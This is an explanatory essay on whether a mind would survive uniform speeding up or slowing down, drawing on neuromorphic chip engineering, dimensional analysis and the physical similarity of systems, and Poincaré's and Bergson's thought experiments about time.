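# Whether a mind survives being sped up or slowed down

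## What does it mean to run a mind faster?

Everything a brain does takes time. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, signals take a few more to cross the brain, and a person takes a few tenths of a second to react to a sound. Running a mind faster means making all these processes take less time, and running it slower means the opposite. Philosophers ask whether there would still be a mind after such a change, and whether an hour of its thinking would still feel like an hour if it took only a few seconds by the clock.

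The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster a process runs than its biological original. A process that originally takes one second takes one millisecond at k = 1,000 and two seconds at k = 0.5, so k also covers slowing down. Uniform rescaling means dividing every duration in a system by the same k, which preserves the order and relative timing of events.

This was long purely a thought experiment, but it now has a partial counterpart in hardware. A group at Heidelberg University builds chips whose circuits follow the same equations as simplified nerve cells, but run thousands of times faster. How this is possible depends on what sets the pace of a nerve cell.

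### What sets the pace of a neuron

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive at contact points called synapses, and each signal pushes the voltage a little up or down. Charge also leaks through the membrane, which draws the voltage back towards a resting value. If enough input arrives before the leak undoes it, the voltage reaches a threshold and the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike to other neurons. The voltage then drops to a reset value and stays there for a short refractory period, during which the neuron cannot fire again.

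Below the threshold, one equation covers the simplest version of this:

C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + I

Here V is the membrane voltage, E its resting value and I the incoming current. C is the capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage by a given step, and g is the conductance of the leak, or how easily charge escapes. With no input, the gap between V and E shrinks exponentially, at a pace that depends only on the ratio

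τ = C/g

This is the time constant. The voltage closes about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the gap to its resting value in one time constant, and about 95% in three. The time constant also determines how long an input keeps affecting the voltage. In a neuron with τ = 10 ms, two small inputs 2 ms apart add up almost fully, but if they are 50 ms apart, less than 1% of the first is left when the second arrives.

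The 63% figure is useful for measuring a neuron's time constant, τ. Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues (2012), in *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*, used it on Spikey, an early Heidelberg chip whose leak they could not measure directly. They set the resting voltage above the threshold, so that each neuron fired repeatedly without input, and put the threshold 63% of the way from reset to rest. Each cycle then lasted one time constant plus one refractory period, so they could calculate τ from the firing rate.

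The same arrangement shows why it matters whether a speedup is uniform. With a time constant of 10 ms and a refractory period of 1 ms, the neuron fires about 91 times a second. Dividing both durations by 1,000 raises the rate to about 91,000 times a second. Dividing only the time constant by 1,000 raises the rate just elevenfold, because the neuron then spends 99% of its time idle in the refractory period. The refractory period is a tenth of the time constant in the original and uniformly rescaled neurons, but a hundred times the time constant when only the time constant is shortened. Such a ratio between quantities of the same kind is called dimensionless because its value does not depend on the units used. Much of the argument about fast minds is about which dimensionless ratios have to stay the same.

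### A chip that runs a thousand times faster

The equation above also describes an ordinary electrical circuit with a leaky capacitor. On Spikey, the capacitor represents the membrane, and the voltage across it represents the membrane voltage. The equation holds for any values of C and g, so a designer can choose them. Time is one of the model's variables, as the review *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* points out, and a physical model can scale it like the others. Speeding the model up raises all firing rates by the same factor. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) attributes Spikey's speed to its capacitances, which are smaller than those of biological nervous systems, and its conductances, which are much higher.

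The group's current chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits, and its dynamics run roughly 1,000 times faster than biology (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025, *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*).

The factor of 1,000 comes from combining a smaller capacitance with a larger leak conductance. In biological terms, Jeltsch and colleagues used a membrane capacitance of 0.2 nanofarads and a typical time constant of 10 ms, which implies a leak conductance of 20 nanosiemens. *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the neuron circuits of BrainScaleS-2 have a capacitance of at most about 2.47 picofarads and time constants that engineers can tune from about 0.6 to 915 microseconds. At the full capacitance, a time constant of 10 microseconds requires a leak conductance of about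 247 nanosiemens. The capacitance is then 81 times smaller than the biological value and the conductance about 12 times larger, which together make the time constant 1,000 times shorter.

Besides what this minimal equation describes, the real circuits include a positive feedback that produces the steep upswing of a spike, and an adaptation current through which a neuron's recent firing affects its response to new input. Digital processors on the same chip handle slower biological changes, such as the making and breaking of connections (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020, *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*).

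When a computer simulates a neuron, it calculates each voltage from the last one, step by step. The analog part of BrainScaleS-2 instead uses real currents to charge a real capacitor, whose voltage physically follows the curve that a simulation would calculate, so "no differential equation gets solved" (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022, *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*). As a result, nobody can pause the network and resume it later, a limitation that Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*, had to design their software around. The analog process also introduces noise. When Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, gave one neuron the same stimulus several times with the same settings, the spikes lined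 up at first and then drifted apart. Each run lasted 1.6 ms, which represents 1.6 seconds of biological time.

Chip engineers often reserve the word "emulation" for physical models of this sort, to distinguish them from software. In discussions of fast minds, the word means any running copy of a brain's dynamics, whether in analog circuits or digital software.

A factor of 1,000 is at the low end of what the Heidelberg group has built. Schemmel, the principal architect of BrainScaleS-2, puts the range of the group's earlier chips at 1,000 to 100,000. In a design by Schemmel, Grübl and colleagues at the top of that range, 10 nanoseconds on the chip equal 1 ms of biological time. Spikey, with 384 neurons, ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, as does the first-generation BrainScaleS system. That system fills a whole silicon wafer and has nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses,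 according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026). Kungl, Schmitt and colleagues note in *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) that a membrane time constant of 10 ms becomes 1 microsecond on that wafer. Users can also lower the speed of BrainScaleS-2 within certain limits if a network needs it, according to Ilmberger and Schemmel.

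Nobody has shown that any of these chips has a mind. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while Ilmberger and Schemmel expect to be able to link at least 120 of their chips, for a total of about 61,000 neurons. The circuits also copy very little of a living cell, and Pehle and colleagues say they are building a replica of a "reductionist view" of the brain. The chips are still useful to the question because they make acceleration concrete. We can identify the components that set k, change them, and ask what a mind would have to be for that change to affect it.

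### How long is a fast year?

The conversions below apply to any process under uniform rescaling. The k = 1,000,000 column covers a speedup ten times that of the fastest Heidelberg chip. The conversions don't show how fast a whole mind could physically run.

| | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time for 1 second of brain activity | 1 millisecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 microsecond |
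| Clock time for 1 day of brain activity | 86 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Clock time for 1 year of brain activity | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Clock time for 80 years of brain activity | 29 days | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| Brain activity in 1 second of clock time | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Brain activity in 1 day of clock time | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |

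"A year of brain activity" means as much activity as a biological brain completes in a year. That may also amount to a year of experience, but this needs an argument. Felt duration (or subjective duration) is how long an experience feels while one is having it, and the table does not include it. It differs from judged duration, which is how long a person believes or estimates that something lasted. For example, a dull afternoon can feel long while it lasts but seem short in memory.

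The specious present is the short stretch of time that we seem to experience all at once. Someone listening to a tune seems to hear one note give way to the next, which would be impossible if experience took in only a single instant. If a mind runs at k = 1,000, does its specious present shrink a thousandfold in clock time along with everything else?

### What speeds up, and what stays behind

"Speeding up a mind" can mean at least three things, depending on how much of the world comes along.

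In a *universal speed-up*, brains, clocks, falling stones, light and everything else in the universe run faster by the same factor. Any instrument that might detect the change would speed up too, so the term may not describe a difference at all.

In a *shared speed-up*, a mind and the source of its inputs speed up together while the rest of the universe does not. The change is plainly real, since anyone outside can time it with a stopwatch. A small version of this set-up exists, though without a mind. Baumbach, Billaudelle and colleagues describe a model of a bee's brain on BrainScaleS-2 that explores its surroundings and finds its way back to the nest. The chip's own processor simulates the surroundings and keeps pace with the neurons. The emulated insect completes about 5.5 biological hours of exploration in 20 seconds, which gives k = 990. The system is also a closed loop, meaning its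 outputs change the inputs it next receives, because where the bee flies determines what reaches its neurons.

A *lone speed-up* accelerates the mind and leaves its world at the old pace. At k = 1,000, a sentence that takes three seconds to say would spread over 50 minutes of the listener's brain activity, and an arm that needs half a second to reach for a cup would take more than eight minutes. People usually have this case in mind when they talk of a speed superintelligence, a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. It is an engineering problem for chips wired to real sensors and motors, and even Spikey had a mild form of it. Pfeil and colleagues report that the data link to its host computer was too slow for the chip, so the system stored input spikes in a memory beside the chip beforehand and played them back at the chip's own speed. The recorded input arrives at the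 right pace but cannot respond to anything the network does.

An argument that works for one of these cases can fail for another. The claim that the mind could not notice the change is plausible for a universal speed-up, and for a shared one if the shelter is complete. It is false for a lone speed-up, because the mind would notice that other people's voices sounded slow.

### What would have to survive

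"Survives" is also ambiguous. It can mean that there is still someone who thinks and feels, rather than a fast mechanism with no experience. It can mean, more strictly, that the experience keeps its character, so that pain hurts in the same way, a tune sounds the same, and a minute's worth of activity still feels like a minute. Or it can mean that the fast mind is the same person as the slow one, so that someone facing the procedure could look forward to waking up from it.

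Whether a sped-up mind is conscious, whether its experience has the same character as before, and whether it is the same individual are separate questions. A fast mind might be conscious but find its experience oddly thin or stretched, in which case a mind has survived but the character of its experience has not. Or a copy made from a brain scan might have exactly the experience the original would have had, while the original goes on living at the old speed. It would still be doubtful whether the copy is the original, particularly if there were two such copies.

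Functionalism is the philosophical view that bears most directly on the first two senses. It holds that something is a pain or a belief because of its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), not because of the material that plays the role. Uniform rescaling preserves the order of causes and effects within a system, so functionalism seems to favour survival, at least if causal roles don't include how long things take by an outside clock. It is disputed whether they include this.

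It helps to separate speed from two changes that usually accompany it in these stories, the move from living tissue to silicon and the making of a copy, because both raise doubts of their own even at k = 1. A fairer test runs the same emulation at two speeds, much as a BrainScaleS-2 user can run a network on the same chip at a lower speed setting. The comparison won't matter to someone who denies that circuits could have a mind at any speed, but anyone who grants that the slower run has a mind has to explain what speeding it up would take away.

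## When do a slow system and a fast one count as the same process?

If the same emulation is run at k = 1 and at k = 1,000, every duration differs between the two runs, yet it is natural to call them one process at two speeds. Physicists and engineers have an exact test for whether two systems count as the same process in this sense, which they developed by studying pendulums, ships and pipes. It is based on dimensional analysis, which uses the units of quantities to work out how they can depend on one another.

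### Units and ratios

Galileo knew how to measure a hanging string whose upper end is out of sight, by swinging a weight on it and counting the swings against those of a pendulum one braccio long (an old Italian unit, roughly an arm's length). In an example that Sterrett (2015) quotes in *Physically Similar Systems*, the long string swings 20 times while the short one swings 240 times, so each long swing takes 12 times as long. The time of a swing is proportional to the square root of the string's length, so the long string measures 12², or 144, braccia.

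The short pendulum is in effect the long one at k = 12. If both start at the same angle, and air resistance is negligible, a film of the short one slowed down twelvefold shows the long one's motion. Dimensional analysis explains why. Jalloh (2024), in *Metaphysics and Convention in Dimensional Analysis, 1914–1917*, works through the case by supposing that the period T depends on the pendulum's mass m, its length l and the acceleration of gravity g through some product of powers:

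T = c · mˣ · lʸ · gᶻ

Here c is a plain number. Both sides must have the same units, because a time cannot equal a mass or a length. The left side is in seconds. On the right, m is in kilograms, l in metres and g in metres per second squared. There are no kilograms on the left, so x = 0. The metres have to cancel, so y + z = 0. One power of seconds has to remain, so −2z = 1. This gives z = −1/2 and y = 1/2, and therefore

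T = c · √(l/g)

The mass has dropped out, and we didn't need to solve an equation of motion. The method does not give the value of c, which can still depend on the angle of the swing because angles have no units.

We can rearrange the result as T · √(g/l) = c. The units on the left cancel, so the left side is a dimensionless ratio. The general rule is Buckingham's theorem, which the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. It lets us rewrite any relation among n quantities measured in r independent units as a relation among n − r independent dimensionless ratios. The pendulum has five quantities (period, length, mass, gravity and widest angle) in three units, which leaves two ratios, T · √(g/l) and the angle. Two pendulums that swing through the same angle must therefore have the same value of T · √(g/l), however long they are.

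The same idea applies to a pendulum's whole motion. Hanche-Olsen (2004) writes the equation of motion with time measured in multiples of √(l/g) instead of seconds. Length and gravity then drop out, and the same equation describes every pendulum, fast or slow.

### From Newton's particles to Buckingham's theorem

Newton seems to have been the first to write of "similar systems". In the *Principia* of 1687 he imagined two sets of particles, matched one to one, with proportional sizes and the same pattern of starting motions. One set took proportionally longer over every motion. He argued that the two sets would go on moving alike "in proportional times" as long as the forces between the particles also scaled in the right way. People who expect a fast mind to think the same thoughts as a slow one make much the same claim about brains.

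The idea became an engineering tool in the nineteenth century, when the British Admiralty needed to know how large ships would behave before building them. The naval architect John Scott Russell had tested many small models and concluded that they didn't help. William Froude showed that models were useful if they ran at the right speed. The model and the ship had to have the same value of v/√(gL), now called the Froude number, where v is the vessel's speed and L its length. Froude tested a model of HMS *Greyhound* at one sixteenth of full size. A model at that scale has the same Froude number as the ship when it moves at a quarter of the ship's speed. It then covers its own length in a quarter of the time the ship takes, so it is a version of the ship at k = 4. Sterrett reports that measurements from the Admiralty's trials of the real *Greyhound* vindicated Froude's method.

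Vaschy had a version of Buckingham's theorem in 1892, and Riabouchinsky had one in 1911, both before Buckingham, according to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Sterrett credits Buckingham mainly with a general definition of *physically similar systems*. If some relation holds among a system's quantities, and those quantities are changed in a way that keeps all the dimensionless ratios in the relation the same, the new system is physically similar to the old one "as regards this relation". Applying this definition requires knowing that the relation exists and which quantities enter into it, but not what the relation is. This makes the definition attractive for brains, whose full equations nobody has.

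### A neuron at two speeds

For a simple model neuron we do have the equations, and can check the claim directly. Dividing the membrane equation by the leak conductance g puts it in a form that is easier to rescale:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I(t)

R is the membrane's resistance, 1/g. The neuron fires when V reaches the threshold, θ, and V then stays at E for the refractory period, p. The spike reaches the next neuron after a delay, d. There it makes the input current jump by a, and this extra current then decays with the synaptic time constant, τₛ.

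Now build a second neuron in which τ, τₛ, p and d are all k times shorter, leave the voltages and the resistance alone, and feed it the same input at k times the pace, I(kt). Its voltage will be V(kt), the original curve squeezed into a kth of the time. To see this, call the squeezed curve W(t) = V(kt). It rises and falls k times as steeply as V, so dW/dt = k · V′(kt), where V′ is the rate of change of V. Multiplying by τ/k gives

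(τ/k) · dW/dt = τ · V′(kt) = −(V(kt) − E) + R · I(kt) = −(W − E) + R · I(kt)

The first and last parts together are the fast neuron's own equation. That equation has only one solution for a given starting voltage and input, so a fast neuron that starts at the same voltage has to follow W.

This covers the voltage between spikes. If the slow neuron reaches its threshold at time t₁, the fast one reaches it at t₁/k. Both reset, and the slow neuron's refractory period ends at t₁ + p while the fast one's ends at (t₁ + p)/k. The same argument then applies until the next spike. The slow neuron's spike reaches the next neuron at t₁ + d, and the fast one's arrives at (t₁ + d)/k and causes a current that decays k times faster, so the next neuron also receives the same input k times faster. Going through the spikes in order extends the result to a whole network, including one with loops, provided that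 external input speeds up by the same factor.

The values in the table are illustrative. The resistance is 50 megohms, each incoming spike adds 0.1 nanoamperes, and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. The last column shows what happens if everything speeds up except the delay.

| | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000, delay unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant, τ | 15 ms | 15 µs | 15 µs |
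| Synaptic time constant, τₛ | 5 ms | 5 µs | 5 µs |
| Refractory period, p | 3 ms | 3 µs | 3 µs |
| Delay, d | 1.5 ms | 1.5 µs | 1.5 ms |
| Input rate, f | 10 spikes/s | 10,000 spikes/s | 10,000 spikes/s |
| τₛ/τ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| p/τ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d/τ | 0.1 | 0.1 | **100** |
| f · τ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R · a/(θ − E) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The neuron has only these five independent ratios, by Buckingham's theorem, because it has eight settings (four durations, the input rate, the resistance, the current jump and the gap between rest and threshold) measured in three units (time, voltage and current). If the input spikes come at irregular intervals, each interval is another duration to divide by k. Only the gap between the resting voltage and the threshold matters, not their individual values, because adding the same amount to every voltage leaves the equation unchanged.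 This allowed Kaiser and colleagues to hold one voltage fixed on BrainScaleS-2 while they varied the others.

Some durations are easy to miss because they are part of another quantity. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) gives the strength of a synapse in coulombs, a unit of charge, which is current multiplied by time. In the example, one spike delivers 0.5 picocoulombs to the slow neuron and must deliver a thousandth of that to the fast one. With the original charge, the fast neuron would get a current 1,000 times too large. The resistance and the current, however, may each change as long as their product stays the same. A BrainScaleS-2 neuron whose leak conductance is 12 times the biological value needs currents 12 times as large to reach the same voltages, and with those currents the last ratio in the table is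 unchanged.

Leaving the delay at 1.5 ms changes only one of the five ratios, but it can drastically change how the network behaves. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal over two paths, one of which takes 1.5 ms longer. In the original, about 90% of the voltage from the first arrival remains when the second arrives, so the two add up and may make the neuron fire. In the last column, the second signal arrives 100 time constants later, when nothing of the first remains. A neuron that fires 10,000 times a second would also send 15 spikes down the line before the first one reached the other end, whereas in the original each spike arrives long before the next one leaves.

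In *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network in software to recognise hand gestures, then ran its last layer on a physical chip and simulated the other two from measurements of the chip. The software neurons had time constants of 50 ms and 5 ms, while those on the chip have time constants of 1 µs and 100 ns. The group therefore sped up the recordings by the same factor, k = 50,000, which shortened a 1.5-second gesture to 30 µs. The hardware identified 93% of the gestures correctly, compared with 98% for the software, a loss the group attributes to imperfections in its circuits. For a second task, recognising handwritten digits, the software neurons had time constants of 10 ms and 1 ms, so the same chip ran that network at k = 10,000. The value of k therefore depends on which slow system we compare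 the chip with.

The duration that did not scale is the circuits' response time, about 14 µs for the three layers together. At k = 50,000 this corresponds to 0.7 seconds of the original gesture. The software neurons respond at once. The delay did little harm because signals in this network run in one direction only, so a late response just postpones the answer. In a network that feeds its outputs back into its inputs, as brains do, it would be an unscaled delay like the one in the table, about 14 time constants long.

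### Changing the clock and changing the thing

Units are only conventions, so it seems suspicious to learn physics from them. Writing a neuron's time constant of 15 ms as 15,000 µs doesn't speed the neuron up. Maruoka (2026), in *Why dimensional analysis works*, answers that a physical quantity is a number multiplied by a unit, and that the number changes in the same way whether we change the unit or the thing itself. The 15,000 becomes 15 if we switch from microseconds to milliseconds, and also if we keep microseconds and the time constant drops to 15 µs. A sped-up neuron and a neuron timed with a different clock can therefore have the same equations with the same numbers in them. An equation that holds in any units will also hold for the faster neuron, if everything in it that involves time changes accordingly.

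Recent mathematical work starts from the equations rather than from the units. A scaling symmetry of a set of differential equations multiplies the quantities by constant factors so that every solution turns into another solution. *Nondimensionalization Is More Science Than Art* (Tanburn, Hendron and colleagues, 2025) presents software that finds all such symmetries for a large class of equations. The software first gives every quantity its own unit, then uses the equations to work out which units have to change together.

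We can do this by hand for the neuron between spikes. The term τ · dV/dt has to be a voltage, so τ and t must change by the same factor. V, E and R · I appear in the same sum, so they must also share a factor, though R and I can split it in any way. That leaves three free factors, for time, voltage and current, which are the three units we counted before. Speeding the neuron up by k is the symmetry that changes only the time factor. The software cannot handle thresholds, resets and delays, so the proof needed a separate step for them.

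Tanburn and colleagues found that a model of how cells control their division has more symmetries than physical units. In such cases, two systems can be versions of the same process even though counting units would not reveal it. Maruoka has a similar example in which a ball hits a soft board. Dimensional analysis leaves four ratios, but a physical model of the board combines them into two, and measurements from different impacts then fall on one curve. So two systems will behave alike if they agree in every ratio that governs their behaviour, but they may also behave alike when some of those ratios differ. The same could be true of brains. A shifted ratio does not by itself make a sped-up brain a different process, but Buckingham's theorem alone can no longer show that it is the same one.

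### Complete and partial similarity

The Froude number is only one of the ratios that matter to a ship. It governs the waves a hull makes, which depend on gravity. The drag of water along the hull depends on viscosity, and the ratio for that is the Reynolds number, vL/ν, where ν is the water's viscosity divided by its density. A model at one sixteenth of full size has to move at a quarter of the ship's speed to match the Froude number, but at 16 times the ship's speed to match the Reynolds number, so it cannot match both in the same water. At the lower speed, its Reynolds number is 1/64 of the ship's, and matching that too would need a liquid with 1/64 of water's ν.

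Two systems are completely similar when they agree in every dimensionless ratio, and partially similar when they agree in only some. Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, point out that complete similarity is impossible in practice unless the two systems are identical. In their example, a 6-metre model towed at 10 knots reaches only about 1/36 of the Reynolds number of a 110-metre submarine moving at 20 knots, so it is a poor guide to turbulence. Testing the model in a fast wind tunnel helps somewhat, but air compresses when it moves too close to the speed of sound, which introduces another ratio that hardly matters to a submarine.

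Partial similarity can still produce close agreement. Bolster and colleagues compare friction measurements from two pipes. One was 34 metres long, carried compressed air, and was part of an apparatus weighing about 25 tons. The other was 28 centimetres long, weighed about an ounce, and carried various gases and liquid helium. Where the Reynolds numbers overlap, the results agree to within about 2%.

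It is hard to know which ratios have to match. In 1914 Lord Rayleigh was still trying to convince aeronautical engineers that the viscosity of air mattered, which many doubted because it is so small. In the same year Stanton and Pannell, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reported that for two pipes to be similar, even the roughness of their walls has to be in proportion. Nobody could have worked out from the units alone that tiny bumps would affect the flow through a whole pipe.

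Like the model ship, a sped-up brain in an unchanged universe cannot keep all its ratios the same. We can shorten a neuron's time constant, but we cannot speed up light. Light covers 4,500 kilometres in 15 ms but only 4.5 kilometres in 15 µs. The width of a brain, about 15 centimetres, therefore goes from a 30-millionth of the distance light travels in one time constant to a 30,000th at k = 1,000. That ratio is still so small that the change probably makes no difference, but changes in other ratios, such as those that involve electrical noise, may matter more. The claim therefore has to be that the ratios that matter stay the same.

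### From the same process to the same mind

Even if a fast brain matches a slow one in every ratio that governs its activity, it takes a further step to conclude that the two have the same mind. Laid out in full, the argument is:

1. A uniformly sped-up brain is physically similar to the original as regards the activity of its neurons.
2. Whether a system has a mind, and what its experience is like, depends only on the dimensionless structure of that activity.
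3. So the sped-up brain has a mind if the original has one, and its experience is the same.

Physics and engineering can support or refute the first premise. The second is a claim about minds, which rescaling an equation cannot prove. In a letter to Rayleigh that Jalloh quotes, Buckingham wrote that physics enters his method "only at the start in deciding what variables should be considered", and that everything after that is logic. The second premise is likewise a decision about variables. It excludes absolute duration, and everything else the ratios omit, from what matters to a mind.

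Buckingham also warned that two systems which are similar in one experiment may behave differently in another. For example, a model can reproduce the waves correctly but not the drag. Someone who doubts the second premise suspects that two brains could likewise have the same pattern of spikes but differ in experience.

For ships, such doubts could be settled by taking the real *Greyhound* to sea and measuring. It is hard to see what the equivalent test would be for minds. Asking the fast brain won't settle the matter, because its answers come from the same activity that we have rescaled. If the first premise holds and the fast brain's inputs keep pace, it will give the same answers as the slow brain, k times sooner. If the slow brain says that the last minute felt like a minute, the fast one will say so too, whether or not the second premise is true.

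Most functionalists would accept the second premise, since rescaling leaves causal roles unchanged. A functionalist might hesitate if only the mind were sped up, but this need not be an objection to the premise. That would change the ratio between the mind's pace and its world's, so the mind and its world together would no longer be similar to what they were.

People have to reject the premise if they think that consciousness depends on something with an absolute size, such as a particular material, a field of a certain strength or a process that takes a certain number of milliseconds. Someone could also accept half of it, holding that a fast brain would be conscious and have the same thoughts in the same order, but that how long the thoughts feel depends on how long they really take.

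Anyone who fully accepts the premise must accept it for slow systems too, since k can be as small as we like. If an emulation is so slow that a one-millisecond spike takes a day, one second of the original's activity takes about 2.7 years. If the original felt pain for that second, the premise implies that the emulation also feels a second of pain, spread over those 2.7 years. Many people find this harder to believe than the fast case. But the ratios are the same at every speed, so if the pain disappears below some speed, something other than the ratios must explain why.

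## If everything sped up together, would anyone notice?

If the felt length of an experience depends on how long it actually lasts, a fast brain's experiences should feel shorter than a slow brain's. A clock outside the brain can measure how long they actually last, but if everything sped up, that clock would speed up too.

### A universe that changes overnight

The best-known puzzle of this kind is about size. In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré supposed that everything in the universe became a thousand times larger overnight. What used to be a metre long is now a kilometre long, and a sleeper's bed and body have grown in proportion. In the morning the sleeper notices nothing, and measuring doesn't help, because the rulers have grown too. Poincaré said that Delboeuf had already emphasized the idea. Gryb and Sloan (2021) quote the passage in *When scale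 is surplus*.

Gryb and Sloan apply the argument to time. Suppose we measure durations by counting the swings of a pendulum. If everything, including the pendulum, went a thousand times faster, a walk that used to take 600 swings would still take 600. According to *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025), Poincaré argued in 1902 that we have no direct experience of absolute time, just as we have none of absolute space.

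Both versions rely on the fact that measuring something means comparing it with something else. Barbour and Lourenço (2026) make this point about all physical measurements in *A Scale-Invariant Theory of the Universe*. We compare a length with a standard length, and a time interval with the period of a clock. If every duration shrinks by the same factor, comparing durations gives the same results as before.

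But an observer also has a sense of time, and it is less obvious that this sense works by comparison with a clock. Almost twenty years before Poincaré's book, another French philosopher had argued that our sense of time would detect a change that instruments could not.

### Bergson's demon

In *Time and Free Will* (1913; first published in French in 1889), Henri Bergson imagines a demon that makes every movement in the universe go twice as fast. Astronomers could keep using their equations, and their eclipse predictions would still come true. According to Bergson, this is because t in an equation stands for a count. Predicting an eclipse in 100 days means predicting that the Earth will turn 100 times before it happens. The demon shortens the intervals between turns without changing the count.

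Bergson calls these intervals duration, and a conscious being has to live through them. He thinks such a being would find less in a day than before, "a decline in the usual storing up of experience" between sunrise and sunset. It would have a vague impression that something about the day was different, but he does not claim that it could measure the change, or even that it would immediately perceive it as a change of quantity.

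The argument has five steps:

1. Physics uses the number of events that coincide with the ticks of a clock, and never the intervals between the ticks.
2. If every motion doubles in speed, these numbers stay the same, so physics registers no change.
3. The intervals are lived duration, which exists only for consciousness.
4. Nobody can shorten a conscious state without changing its quality.
5. So consciousness would register a change that physics cannot.

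Bergson defends the fourth step by arguing that a feeling that lasted half as many days would lack thousands of the impressions that gave it its depth. That is true of a feeling that ends early, but the demon speeds everything up, so every impression still occurs, just as a tune played at double tempo still has all its notes.

Bergson anticipated this reply. He admits that if we halve a feeling and the rest of a person's history with it, we seem to get the same life on a smaller scale. He answers that conscious states are processes, not things, and that we must go through all their phases. But the demon's victims do go through all the phases, only faster. Bergson could add that impressions blend into one another and we cannot really count them, so it makes no sense to say that the fast day contains "the same number". He does hold this view, but it makes it harder for him to argue from the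 thousands of impressions that a shorter feeling would lack.

### What would register the change?

The more serious difficulty is that the brain's processes are also movements. Between sunrise and sunset, a brain in the accelerated universe fires as many spikes as before and lays down the same memories. To notice that the day was short, a person would have to compare it with memories of earlier days, and to tell anyone they would have to speak or write, which are also movements. If the demon has made every movement exactly like the old one but twice as fast, the person will say in the evening what they would have said anyway.

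So if the impression of a short day changes what people do, for example by making them complain, then their lips are no longer making the old movements at double speed, and the demon's doubling can't fully explain their behavior. Otherwise, the impression never affects what anyone says or does, and if memories depend on the brain, nobody can remember it either.

Bergson would probably choose the first option. In his book he defends free will and argues that nobody can foresee a free act the way astronomers foresee an eclipse. He could therefore accept that the planets would keep to their equations while people behaved differently. But this would require that the brain not set the pace of consciousness. Bergson comes close to saying so when he writes that we can vary the astronomer's unit of time only by treating the series of conscious states as an "invariable basis".

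On this reading, the demon accelerates the world, including the brain, but leaves consciousness at its old pace, so the speed-up is not universal. The mind then runs at k = 0.5 relative to its world, which is why its days seem short. Bergson's conclusion follows only because he assumes that a mind can keep its own pace while its brain runs faster. Someone who expects mind and brain to speed up together would deny that assumption.

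He also allows that consciousness could have other paces. He imagines one so slow that it perceives a planet's whole path at once, the way we see a shooting star as one line of fire. If minds can differ this much, something must determine the pace of each, and the brain is an obvious candidate.

Bergson has a stronger argument if he drops the claim that anyone would notice the change. The equations of astronomy hold however much experience a day contains, so we cannot use them to work out how much it contains, even if mind and brain always speed up together. Anyone who claims that the accelerated day would feel like a full day, or that it would feel shorter, therefore needs a theory of felt duration as well as the equations. But if the day did feel shorter in a way that nobody could notice or remember, this would fit badly with Bergson's own view that consciousness perceives duration directly.

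### Doubling is harder than it sounds

If the demon doubled the speed of everything at midnight but left the laws of physics alone, everyone would notice. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and at this distance anything faster than about 42 kilometres per second escapes the Sun's gravity. At 60 kilometres per second, the Earth would leave the solar system. Doubling the speed of air molecules would quadruple their energy of motion, which would heat air at 20 °C to about 900 °C.

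To keep the planets on their old paths, the demon has to change the forces as well. If x(t) is the old path of a body, the fast version is x(kt), with k times the velocity and k² times the acceleration. Force is mass times acceleration, so with the same masses and distances every force must be k² times as large. The gravitational force between two bodies a distance r apart is G · m₁ · m₂/r², so the gravitational constant, G, must also increase by a factor of k². To double all speeds, the demon must quadruple G.

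Gryb and Sloan's treatment of planetary orbits shows that, if gravity keeps its strength, multiplying all distances in an orbit by some number β and all times by β^(3/2) gives another orbit that the laws allow. A planet can therefore go round in half the time if its orbit shrinks to 63% of its original size. To go round that fast at the original size, it would need stronger gravity.

How the other constants would have to change depends on their units. With lengths and masses fixed, each "per second" in a constant's units multiplies its value by k.

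| Quantity | Units | Change needed for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light, c | m/s | × 2 |
| Planck's constant, ħ, which sets the scale of quantum effects | kg·m²/s | × 2 |
| Gravitational constant, G | m³/(kg·s²) | × 4 |
| Electric force between two electrons times their distance squared, K | kg·m³/s² | × 4 |
| Average energy of motion of an air molecule | kg·m²/s² | × 4 |

The radius of a hydrogen atom is proportional to ħ²/(m · K), where m is the mass of the electron. Both ħ² and K have quadrupled, so atoms stay the same size, and so do rulers. The ratio K/(ħ · c), known as the fine-structure constant, stays at about 1/137 because K has quadrupled while ħ and c have each doubled.

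If the demon sped up everything except light, this constant would double. Many of the lines in an atom's spectrum are groups of closely spaced lines. The gaps within these groups would become about four times as wide relative to the gaps between the main lines, so a physicist could discover the change the next morning.

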